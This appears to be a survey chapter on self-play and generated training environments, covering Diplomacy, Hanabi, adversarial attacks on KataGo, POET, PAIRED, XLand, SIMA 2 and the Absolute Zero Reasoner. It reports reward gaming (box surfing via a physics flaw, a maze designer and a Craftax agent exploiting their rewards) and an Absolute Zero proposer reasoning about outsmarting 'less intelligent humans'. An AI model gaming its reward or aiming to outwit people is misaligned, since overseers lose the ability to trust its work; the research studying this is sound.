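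DORA settled on conventions that only its copies shared. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent in games with six copies of another, where an equal share of the score is 14.3 percent:

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, trained on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
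| The separate DORA | The original DORA | 3.2% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the two agents had the same design and training method and differed only in their random starting point, yet neither could fit in with the other. DORA had learned one of several ways to play Diplomacy well, and which one it learned depended on chance.

More computing power doesn't solve this. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) argue that a cooperative game can have any number of workable conventions, and people use only a few of them. In their example, agents trained from scratch that could send each other free-form messages would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

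Their solution was to keep human play as a permanent reference. In the method behind their later agent, Diplodocus, each player tries to maximize its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a network that imitates people. At each step of the calculation, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to

exp[(Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)]

*Q* is the action's average reward so far, and τ is the probability the imitation network gives that action. λ sets how strongly the player is pulled towards human play, and κ shrinks towards zero as the calculation goes on. Suppose people choose action A 80 percent of the time and action B 20 percent, but B has a slightly higher *Q*, 0.25 against 0.20. With κ at zero, the player chooses B 29 percent of the time when λ is 0.1 and 97 percent of the time when λ is 0.01. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of λ values, some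 closer to human habit than others, and uses a low λ itself. It therefore models the others as fairly human and responds with strong play.

The 2022 team tested four agents in 200 games, each with one agent and six people. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, while DORA ranked 32nd. DORA's average score of 13 percent was close to an equal one-seventh share, so it was an ordinary player in this group. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

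Starting from human play wasn't enough in Diplomacy either. One agent began with human play, moved away from it as it trained freely, and scored 15 percent in a mixed field of programs, compared with 28 or 29 percent for the two versions of Diplodocus. AlphaStar benefited from a similar penalty, but for a different reason. In StarCraft, human games helped the learner find strong strategies, which a better exploration method could in principle also do. In Diplomacy, the agent also has to learn the other players' habits, and self-play contains no information about them.

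### Hanabi and unfamiliar partners

The card game Hanabi is a cooperative example of the same point. Players share a single score, and each can see everyone's cards but their own. They have a limited supply of hints about color or number, so a good team makes each hint mean more than its literal content. One team might use "this card is blue" to mean "play it now", while another might use it to mean "keep it".

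Agents that train with copies of themselves can develop arbitrary codes and reach high scores together, but they do badly with partners who never learned the codes. Bakhtin and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which agents trained by simple self-play did poorly in Hanabi with people or human-like partners. The rules and scoring stay the same after training, but the partners change, and in a cooperative game the partners are part of the task. Some methods that try to avoid arbitrary codes without human data have had some success in simplified settings, but Bakhtin and colleagues note that nobody had shown them to match people in large cooperative games.

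### Gaps in superhuman Go programs

A superhuman Go program can lose badly, which is surprising because Go has all five features and should be the best case for self-play. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat it. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of each game, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

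The first successful adversary exploited the scoring rules. It claimed one corner and scattered a few stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. A human opponent would have agreed that those stones were dead. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules they still count, and KataGo can't score the territory around them until it captures them. KataGo passed too early and the adversary passed as well, which ended the game. The adversary's win was indisputable under the rules, although people would have considered KataGo the winner. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9 percent of these games, even though it had trained under the same rules.

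Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. Human experts have learned to use the same attack against several Go programs. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so the ranking is circular.

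AlphaZero's method has the same kind of weakness. Wang and colleagues report that a separate team beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90 percent of games when the replica didn't search and 65 percent when it used 800 simulations.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with these rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the result along with two defences of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which doesn't build up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. Each defence fell to a newly trained adversary:

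| Version under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, and after the nine rounds, one new attack won 81 percent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 percent at 4,096. However, the defended programs learned to handle only particular rings, whereas a human player who understands one can easily deal with the others.

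The most likely explanation is that the self-play curriculum gives the learner little practice with large rings, because two copies of a strong program seldom build them against each other. Both copies also share the same blind spot. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play for this reason, but they reached that view by elimination, after the vision transformer also failed. They acknowledge that the problem may lie in deep learning more generally. The nine-round experiment gives some support to this second possibility, because that program practised against attackers and still lost to new ones.

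Go programs also make mistakes when nobody is trying to trick them. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared KataGo with a program that can solve certain endgames exactly. Starting from one set of winning positions, KataGo kept the win in 90.8 percent of games. In one textbook problem with a single winning move, KataGo failed to find it even after more than 200,000 simulations.

The minimax guarantee applies to an idealized form of self-play that covers the whole game, but real training runs cover only the positions that the learner's own play reaches. DORA had the same weakness in two-player Diplomacy. It beat top human players, but an opponent trained to exploit it won 90.5 percent of their games. Self-play has produced programs that are superhuman against normal opponents, which is a lower standard than being hard for any opponent to beat.

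### What each missing feature cost

| Feature | Where it was missing | What developers used instead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, cheap simulator | MuZero's search | A learned model | MuZero still had to play real games |
| | StarCraft II, for looking ahead | 971,000 human games | Elo of 149 without them, 1,540 with them |
| Two-player zero-sum play | Seven-player Diplomacy | Human play as a permanent reference | 32nd place without it, 1st with it |
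| Same game in training and in use | Hanabi with new partners | Methods that discourage private codes | Poor teamwork with people |
| Fixed and complete rules | StarCraft II, slightly | A restricted test | Three of seven maps left out |
| Indisputable score | None of these games | Nothing | Unknown |

The evidence is thinnest for the rules and the score. StarCraft II provides one small test of changing rules. Blizzard, its publisher, replaced some of the game's maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's evaluation, and DeepMind chose to play only on the four that remained rather than retrain. Every game here had a reliable score. Even in Hanabi and seven-player Diplomacy, where self-play led agents to conventions that people don't share, a program could add up the points, so researchers could see that something had gone wrong.

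## Agents trained in generated worlds: POET, PAIRED and XLand

In self-play, the opponent gets stronger as the learner does, but the rest of the training environment stays the same. From around 2019, several research groups tried to generate that too, including terrain, obstacles and goals.

### Hide-and-seek and a flaw in the physics

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment falls between self-play and generated worlds. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The hiders scored +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. For the first 40 percent of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place but got no reward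 for it.

The two teams went through six stages. At first they ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of locked boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected no further strategies. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

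Each team's changes to the arena set a new problem for the other, so the agents were making part of their own training environment. But riding a box, or "box surfing", worked only because of a quirk in the simulator. Agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box and holding on to it could move itself and the box together. The reward depended only on who could see whom, so training reinforced this trick like any other, and the hiders then had to learn to defend against a move that is impossible outside the simulator.

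On several tests of abilities such as navigation and construction, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster or reached higher final scores than untrained ones, but Baker and colleagues say the differences were not drastic. They also found that fewer of the six stages appeared when they randomized the arena less, which suggests that varied worlds matter as well as good opponents.

### POET: terrains that evolve with their walkers

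*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) used an algorithm to generate the terrain. The learner is a simulated two-legged walker crossing a two-dimensional obstacle course. It earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting and for effort, and loses 100 points for falling. It has solved a course when it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

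POET keeps a list of up to 20 terrains, each paired with its own walker. The list begins with flat ground and an untrained walker, and POET then repeats three steps:

1. It creates new terrains by mutation. Once a terrain's walker scores at least 200, POET can copy the terrain and randomly change some of its settings: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. A new terrain joins the list only if the walker it inherits scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out terrains that are too hard or too easy. POET gives priority to terrains unlike the ones it has already made, and drops the oldest when the list is full.
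2. It trains each walker on its own terrain.
3. It tries walkers on each other's terrains, and replaces a terrain's walker whenever another one does better.

The third step, transfer, can help in an unexpected direction, from harder terrain to easier terrain. In one run, the walker on flat ground had settled into a crouching shuffle. POET then generated a variant of that terrain with small stumps, and the walker there kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET later moved this upright walker back to the flat terrain, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the croucher after the same amount of training. POET made roughly 19,000 attempts per run to replace a walker through transfer, and about half succeeded.

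To test whether the generated curriculum was necessary, the researchers trained new walkers directly on three terrains that POET had solved, with five runs on each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the hard obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

A hand-designed curriculum did better. It started on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards the target, using as much computation as POET had used to reach that target. It often reached the easiest of three classes of target terrain but fell short on the two harder classes. Terrains in the hardest class had stumps at least 1.2 times as high, gaps at least twice as wide and ground at least 4.5 times as rough as in a standard version of the course. POET solved none of these hardest terrains when the researchers switched off transfer.

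The comparisons with direct training and with the hand-designed curriculum favor POET somewhat, because they used terrains POET had already solved as targets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose a terrain in advance and count on POET to reach it. Comparing POET with and without transfer is a fairer test, since both versions chose their own terrains, and it gives good evidence that progress on one terrain depended on skills learned on others.

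POET could make obstacles harder, but it couldn't invent a new kind of obstacle or a goal other than walking forward. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes a successor meant to go further, on the grounds that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimization.

### PAIRED: rewarding the designer for regret

POET's developers picked the limits of 50 and 300 for this particular walker. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) looked for a rule that would find the right difficulty automatically. In their method, PAIRED, a neural network designs a maze. It places the learner, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time, and it learns from its own reward.

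An obvious choice is to reward the designer when the learner fails. But the surest way to make the learner fail is to wall off the goal, and a learner gains nothing from a maze that nobody can solve. PAIRED rewards the designer for the learner's *regret* instead. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score in a maze and the learner's score:

Regret = (best achievable score) − (learner's score)

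Nobody knows the best achievable score in a newly made maze, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent that trains on the same mazes. Both agents make several attempts, and PAIRED estimates how far the learner falls short by subtracting its average score from the second agent's best.

Suppose an agent scores 0 if it never reaches the goal and up to 1 if it does, with more for getting there quickly. The designer is considering three mazes:

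| Maze | Learner's average | Second agent's best | Designer's reward for failure alone | Designer's reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: walls surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial: the goal is next to the start | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Learnable: the goal is behind a long wall | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

If the designer's reward is the negative of the learner's score, the impossible maze gives the highest possible reward, 0, so the designer has no incentive to build anything else. If the reward is regret, the impossible and trivial mazes both give 0 because the two agents do equally well on them, and the learnable maze gives the highest reward, 0.6.

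Rewarding the designer for regret also leads it to choose the easiest maze that the learner can't yet solve. Suppose the learner fails both a maze with a short detour and one with a long detour, while the second agent scores 0.8 on the first and 0.5 on the second because the long detour takes more time. The designer gets a higher reward for the maze with the short detour. Once the learner has mastered that maze, its regret falls to zero and the designer has to move on to a harder one.

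The accuracy of the estimate depends on how capable the second agent is. If a maze is solvable but too hard for both agents, the true regret is large but the estimate is zero. Later methods estimate regret differently, for example from errors in the learner's own predictions or, with language models, from hints.

PAIRED has a mathematical guarantee that resembles the one for board games. The designer and the second agent both receive the regret as their reward, and the learner receives its negative. If we treat the designer and the second agent as one player, they are in a two-player zero-sum game against the learner. When this game reaches an equilibrium in which the pair's joint strategy is the best possible reply to the learner, the learner's policy π^P solves

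min over π^P of [ max over π^A and θ of ( U^θ(π^A) − U^θ(π^P) ) ]

Here θ is the maze, π^A is the second agent's policy and U is the score. In words, the learner has made its worst-case regret as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that if success and failure are clearly distinct, and some policy succeeds in every solvable maze, then a learner that minimizes worst-case regret will also succeed in all of them. They also note that training with several agents may never reach an equilibrium.

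The researchers tested the trained agents, without further training, on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's learner succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at a maze called Labyrinth and 18 percent at one called Maze. The success rates were 10 and 0 percent when the designer was rewarded only for the learner's failure, and 0 percent on both when obstacles were placed at random. Rewarding the designer for regret therefore produced better training mazes, though the learner still failed most attempts at both test mazes.

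PAIRED's designer can also find easy ways to earn its reward. On a car-racing task, Jiang found that the designer often made simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent better than the learner. These tracks produced regret but taught the learner little. Jiang got more challenging tracks from a simpler approach, prioritized level replay, which generates tracks at random and keeps returning to those with the highest estimated regret.

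### XLand and AdA: billions of tasks from one set of parts

Mazes and obstacle courses vary the world but keep one goal, while DeepMind's XLand varies both. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines an XLand task as a 3D world, a goal for each player and a set of other players. Goals combine simple relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding" with *and*, *or* and *not*. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. A player receives a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is met.

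A few parts are enough to make an enormous number of tasks. A world of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10^16 possible layouts, and about 200 basic relations give more than 10^37 two-player games. Most of these tasks are useless to a given agent at a given time, so the training process accepts a task only if it passes three tests:

- The agent rarely gets a high score on it.
- The agent reliably does better than a player that acts at random.
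- The random player does badly.

The process tries each candidate task ten times with the agent and ten times with the random player. The thresholds could be set, for example, to reject any task on which the agent scored more than 450 out of 900 in even one attempt. They change during training. The researchers train several agents at once, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperforms another, a copy of it with slightly altered thresholds replaces the weaker one.

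The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. The researchers tested it on 11,746 tasks it had never seen, and it earned some reward on every one that a person could have solved. This tests breadth more than skill, since meeting the goal for a single step was enough to count. On a separate set of handwritten tasks, it averaged 585 out of a maximum of 900. When the training tasks were not carefully chosen, the score that the agent matched or exceeded on 90 percent of tasks fell by about 65 percent.

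*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent trained in a successor to XLand that added hidden rules. Certain objects turn into others when they meet, and AdA often had to find out which ones by experiment. The new version allows more than 10^40 tasks. DeepMind combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion tasks, then used a version of Jiang's replay method to select those with high estimated regret. This worked much better than choosing tasks from the pool at random, and better than selecting them with an improved form of XLand's tests.

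AdA gets several tries at each new task and can remember earlier ones, but its network doesn't change between tries. On 1,000 new tasks from the same source, extra tries improved its score more than 80 percent of the time. On 30 tasks written by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

AdA's ability depended on the worlds it trained in, as one of the hand-written tasks shows. The task required using one object as a tool to move another, which people could do but AdA couldn't. The researchers point out that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Even with 25 billion tasks, the generator gave AdA almost no practice at this. The researchers also found that making the network bigger helped less when the worlds were simple.

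### Where the work stands in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems use large AI models to widen the range of training worlds. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model to write levels as short programs for Craftax, a survival game with monsters, dungeons and crafting. A program can arrange the map, give the agent starting equipment, change the combat rules and set a goal. The language model starts from a level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing variants, if any, are still too hard. Given the agent's success rates on various skills, the model then writes a new level to help the agent progress.

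The system ranks levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where *p* is the agent's solve rate, instead of by regret. Learnability is highest for a level the agent solves half the time and 0 for one it always or never solves. Mitsides and colleagues chose it because earlier research had found that the usual approximations of regret poorly predict which levels an agent can learn from. AlphaStar's developers used the same formula to choose opponents for struggling learners.

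Agents trained this way scored 17 percent higher in the full game than agents trained by the best earlier method, and sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained by earlier methods never won. More capable language models wrote better curricula. But the researchers had to add a large bonus for completing each level's goal. Without it, the agent went after the easy rewards that Craftax gives for things like eating and collecting materials, and its failures didn't show the language model whether a level was too hard or the agent had ignored the goal.

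Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 relies on AI models for more of the training environment. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes the system as a version of the company's Gemini model that plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Most of its initial training data came from people playing games. It can then practise without further demonstrations, as Gemini proposes tasks and estimates a reward for each attempt. According to InfoQ (2025), the system stores these attempts and uses them to train the next version, which can succeed at tasks that earlier versions failed.

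A model can also generate the worlds, as Genie 3 does when it creates a 3D world from a text prompt or an image and updates it in real time as the agent acts. Google DeepMind (2025) found that SIMA 2 could find its way around these worlds and follow instructions in them. The news site The Decoder reports that the company also tested SIMA 2's self-improvement there.

With Genie 3, models supply the world, the task and the verifier, which is closer to full automation than any earlier system discussed here. But the learner didn't create these models, and Gemini learned largely from human data. The setup also has fewer safeguards against mistakes. A game engine applies its rules consistently, even when they contain a flaw like the one behind box surfing. Genie 3 instead predicts what the world should look like next, and Gemini judges whether the agent succeeded, so an error by either could end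 up in the training data.

The table shows what limits each system's worlds and goals:

| System | Physics | Possible worlds | Form of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | A physics simulator | Arenas with boxes, ramps and walls | See, or avoid being seen |
| POET | A 2D walking simulator | Five obstacle settings | Walk forward |
| PAIRED | A grid maze | Positions of the start, goal and obstacles | Reach the goal |
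| XLand and AdA | A 3D game engine | Set tiles and objects, plus transformation rules in AdA | Combinations of set relations |
| Mitsides and colleagues | The Craftax engine | Programs that the engine accepts | Combinations of Craftax achievements |
| SIMA 2 with Genie 3 | Genie 3's predictions | Worlds that a prompt or image can specify | Instructions that Gemini writes and scores |

In every row but the last, people set all three by hand, and the system chose among the possibilities they left open. Those possibilities have grown from five numbers to whole programs. In the last row, people still train the models and decide how to use them, but they no longer write the physics or list the possible goals.

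### Is open-endedness essential to superhuman AI?

Clune (2019), who also worked on POET, argues in *AI-GAs* that this kind of research could lead to general AI. He contrasts the usual "manual AI approach", in which people design the parts of an intelligent system, with an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns how to produce one. Such an algorithm would have to discover good network architectures, discover good learning algorithms and generate effective learning environments. Clune thinks either approach could produce general AI first and that both are worth pursuing.

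The main evidence that this is possible is biological evolution, a fairly simple process that produced human intelligence. Evolution created problems along with solutions. For example, trees with high leaves were a problem for animals, and giraffes were one solution. But evolution took more than a billion years and used the whole natural world as its simulator, so we can infer little from it about how much computation an artificial version would need or how simple its worlds could be.

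Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) go further in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, arguing that any superhuman AI must be open-ended and that systems built on large pretrained models now have the ingredients to achieve this. They define a system as open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer judges both novel and learnable. Random noise doesn't qualify because it teaches the observer nothing, and a repeated puzzle doesn't because it soon stops being new.

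The broadest kind of superhuman ability probably requires going beyond any fixed set of problems and answers that people provide, because a system with that ability would have to keep making discoveries. The experiments support the narrower claim that agents learn more when their tasks adapt to their progress. POET, XLand, AdA and the Craftax agents all did better with adaptive tasks than with random or fixed ones.

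None of these experiments shows improvement that continues indefinitely, though. Hide-and-seek produced six stages of strategy, POET's obstacles had maximum sizes, and AdA struggled with situations that XLand rarely generated. Mitsides and colleagues describe a familiar pattern of fast early progress followed by a plateau in complex worlds. AlphaZero is also a counterexample if "superhuman" can refer to a single skill, because it surpassed people at games whose rules never changed.

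The history of the field so far favors the manual approach. Hughes and colleagues attribute the recent surge in AI's general abilities mainly to training on internet-scale data, which is overwhelmingly a record of what people have written and made. They propose building open-ended systems on top of models trained this way. The Craftax results give that plan some support, since the language model wrote useful levels without anyone listing them in advance. However, the language model didn't learn from the agent's progress, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can keep setting useful problems as its own abilities grow.

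## Absolute Zero: a language model that sets itself programming puzzles

PAIRED and XLand matched mazes and game worlds to an agent's ability. A language model could do the same with written problems, but it needs a source of correct answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code. Its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses one language model as both a proposer, which writes short programs, and a solver, which answers questions about them.

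### One program, three puzzles

Suppose the proposer writes a program that adds up the odd numbers in a list, and chooses [3, 4, 6, 7] as its input:

```python
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1)
```

Python runs the program and returns 10. The system can now hide the output, the input or the program, and have the solver work out the missing part.

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks the answer |
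|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [3, 4, 6, 7] | The output, 10 | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and 10 | Any input that gives 10, such as [1, 9] | Runs the program on the suggested input |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a hint | A program that fits them | Runs the suggested program on further inputs |

For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes a set of inputs and a short message about what the program does. The solver sees half of the input-output pairs. If these include [2, 5] → 5 and [4, 4, 9] → 9, the solver might wrongly guess that the program returns the largest number. A hidden pair such as [3, 7] → 10 would expose the mistake.

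Training repeats four steps:

1. The proposer sees up to six earlier puzzles and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the new program, rejects it if it fails certain checks, and otherwise records the output. Every valid puzzle goes into a store that later proposals draw on.
3. The solver attempts the puzzles, and Python marks its answers.
4. Both roles receive rewards, and training updates the single set of weights they share. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, so an easy task type doesn't look like good work.

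The proposer doesn't have to be able to solve its own puzzles, because Python runs each program and computes the correct output. The model can therefore set itself problems beyond its current ability without adding wrong answers to its training data.

### The proposer's reward

The solver gets 1 for a correct answer and loses half a point for a wrong one, and either role loses a full point for a badly formatted response. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate *s*, which the system estimates from eight attempts:

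reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and otherwise 1 − s

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward. The table's last column shows the other learnability formula, s(1 − s), which the Craftax researchers used to rank levels.

| Solve rate | Proposer's reward | s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 7/8 | 7/64 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 7/8 | 1/8 | 7/64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the Craftax formula, the Absolute Zero reward is highest for puzzles that the solver solves only rarely. Chance weakens this preference, because a puzzle that the solver fails in all eight attempts gets no reward. With a true solve rate of 1/8, this happens about a third of the time. For a true solve rate s, the average reward is (1 − s) − (1 − s)⁸, which is highest when s is about 26 percent.

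### What the checks exclude

A program must run without errors and return something. It must not use forbidden modules, such as those that start other processes or read the computer's settings. It must also be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The system tests this by running each program twice, and it also forbids the modules for random numbers, dates and times. The prompt separately tells the proposer to avoid files, network requests and anything that takes more than ten seconds.

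These rules keep the verifier simple, but they exclude anything that involves chance, long delays or the outside world. A typical machine-learning experiment would be excluded because it starts from random weights and runs for hours. Zhao and colleagues regard programs with random behavior as an important extension.

None of the checks test whether a puzzle is worth solving. Some programs contained comments explaining the code, or variables that revealed the answer. Performance fell when the team removed these. The team suggests that the comments served as hints that made some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable.

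### Results

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which they had used in training. The overall score is the average of the coding average and the mathematics average. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are families of openly available models, and 3B means 3 billion parameters.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Gain |
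|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

Bigger Coder models gained more, and the weakest starting model gained least. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although all the training puzzles were about code. The 7B Coder model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, while two earlier models that started from the same model and trained on 22,000 curated coding problems had gained only about 4. But some of the mathematics tests are very small. The rise from 6.7 to 20.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question American competition, means six correct answers instead of two.

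The 7B Coder version also beat Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model of its size and kind, by 1.8 points overall. Open-Reasoner-Zero had trained on 57,000 curated problems, but it started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B. Starting from that same model, Absolute Zero scored 46.8, compared with 48.6 for Open-Reasoner-Zero. Training on self-made puzzles therefore worked almost as well as training on a large human-curated collection, and the Coder version led because it started from a stronger model.

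The learned curriculum mattered less than one would expect from the design. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, the 7B model's overall score fell by 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell by 3 points when they stopped showing the proposer earlier puzzles, and by 3.5 when they used only deduction puzzles. Extra rewards for complicated or unusual programs made no significant difference. In another experiment, the proposer had to build new programs out of old ones, and it often just returned the old program's result unchanged.

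*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) found that the puzzles got harder as training went on. But replacing the proposer's reward with one that is highest when the solver succeeds half the time lowered final accuracy by 2 percent. A similar reward had worked in R-Zero, a system in which the model also marks its own answers. Variety among the puzzles seems to have helped the Absolute Zero Reasoner more than precise control of their difficulty.

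### What "zero data" leaves out

Zhao and colleagues compare Absolute Zero to AlphaZero. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle means that nobody supplied training problems or answers, apart from one optional starter program that returns its input unchanged. This saves real work, since comparable systems used thousands of curated problems.

People still designed much of the setup. They wrote the interpreter, which serves as both environment and verifier, and chose the three task types and the reward. In the prompts, they told the proposer to set an "I.Q. test" that demands deep algorithmic reasoning, and suggested ingredients such as trees, graphs and dynamic programming. The model chose the programs and inputs within this setup.

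The biggest human contribution is the pretrained model. AlphaZero's network started from random weights and could still play legal games, because the rules program listed the legal moves. A language model with random weights would produce gibberish that almost never ran, so the loop would have almost nothing to reward. Before its first puzzle, Qwen2.5 Coder had already learned from an enormous amount of human-written code and text, including many examples of good behavior.

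Less human input also means less human control over what the proposer writes. In the Llama run, the proposer's reasoning about one puzzle included the aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The prompt called for a puzzle that would be hard for a test subject, so this may just be an odd elaboration of the instructions. Zhao and colleagues still take it as a sign that such systems need oversight.

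### Does the training add abilities or bring them out?

Because the model starts with so much human knowledge, self-set puzzles might teach it something new or only make it more reliable at using what it already knows. In the second case, improvement will stop once the model makes full use of its pretraining. The same question arises for all *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a model trains on problems whose answers a program can check.

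The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves problem A 30 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90 percent on A but lowers it to zero on B. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a more than 99 percent chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only A.

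*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models scored higher when *k* was small, but base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard arithmetic problems that it had answered correctly at least once, they found a valid solution to 24. By contrast, training a small model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did extend what it could solve. Several of these researchers, including Zhao, also worked on Absolute Zero.

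Chae and colleagues ran the test on the Absolute Zero Reasoner itself, at 3B and 7B parameters. It beat the base model with few attempts and fell behind with many, though the latter gap was not statistically significant. They also argue formally that the method can't produce answers to which the base model gives zero probability, because each update only multiplies an answer's existing probability by some factor.

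This argument is weaker than it appears, because language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero. Before training, AlphaGo Zero's random network also gave every brilliant move some small probability, but it couldn't yet play superhuman Go. Chae and colleagues also make a version of the argument for very small probabilities, but it limits only how much a probability can grow in each update, and that growth can compound over many updates. The practical obstacle is that training can't reward a good answer until the model produces it.

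Research from 2026 supports parts of both views. In a small test of a 14B model, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a drop of one problem in 30. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) shows that training may need to change few of a model's token choices. It had a base model write solutions but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions. The combination recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training and solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did.

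A model can also gain new abilities while the total number of problems it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable, so the total fell. When training used only problems from the hardest group, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

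Scale may matter too. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model. Its success over 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening. But they still regard pretraining as a "rigid upper bound", because reinforcement learning can't supply mathematical concepts that were absent from pretraining.

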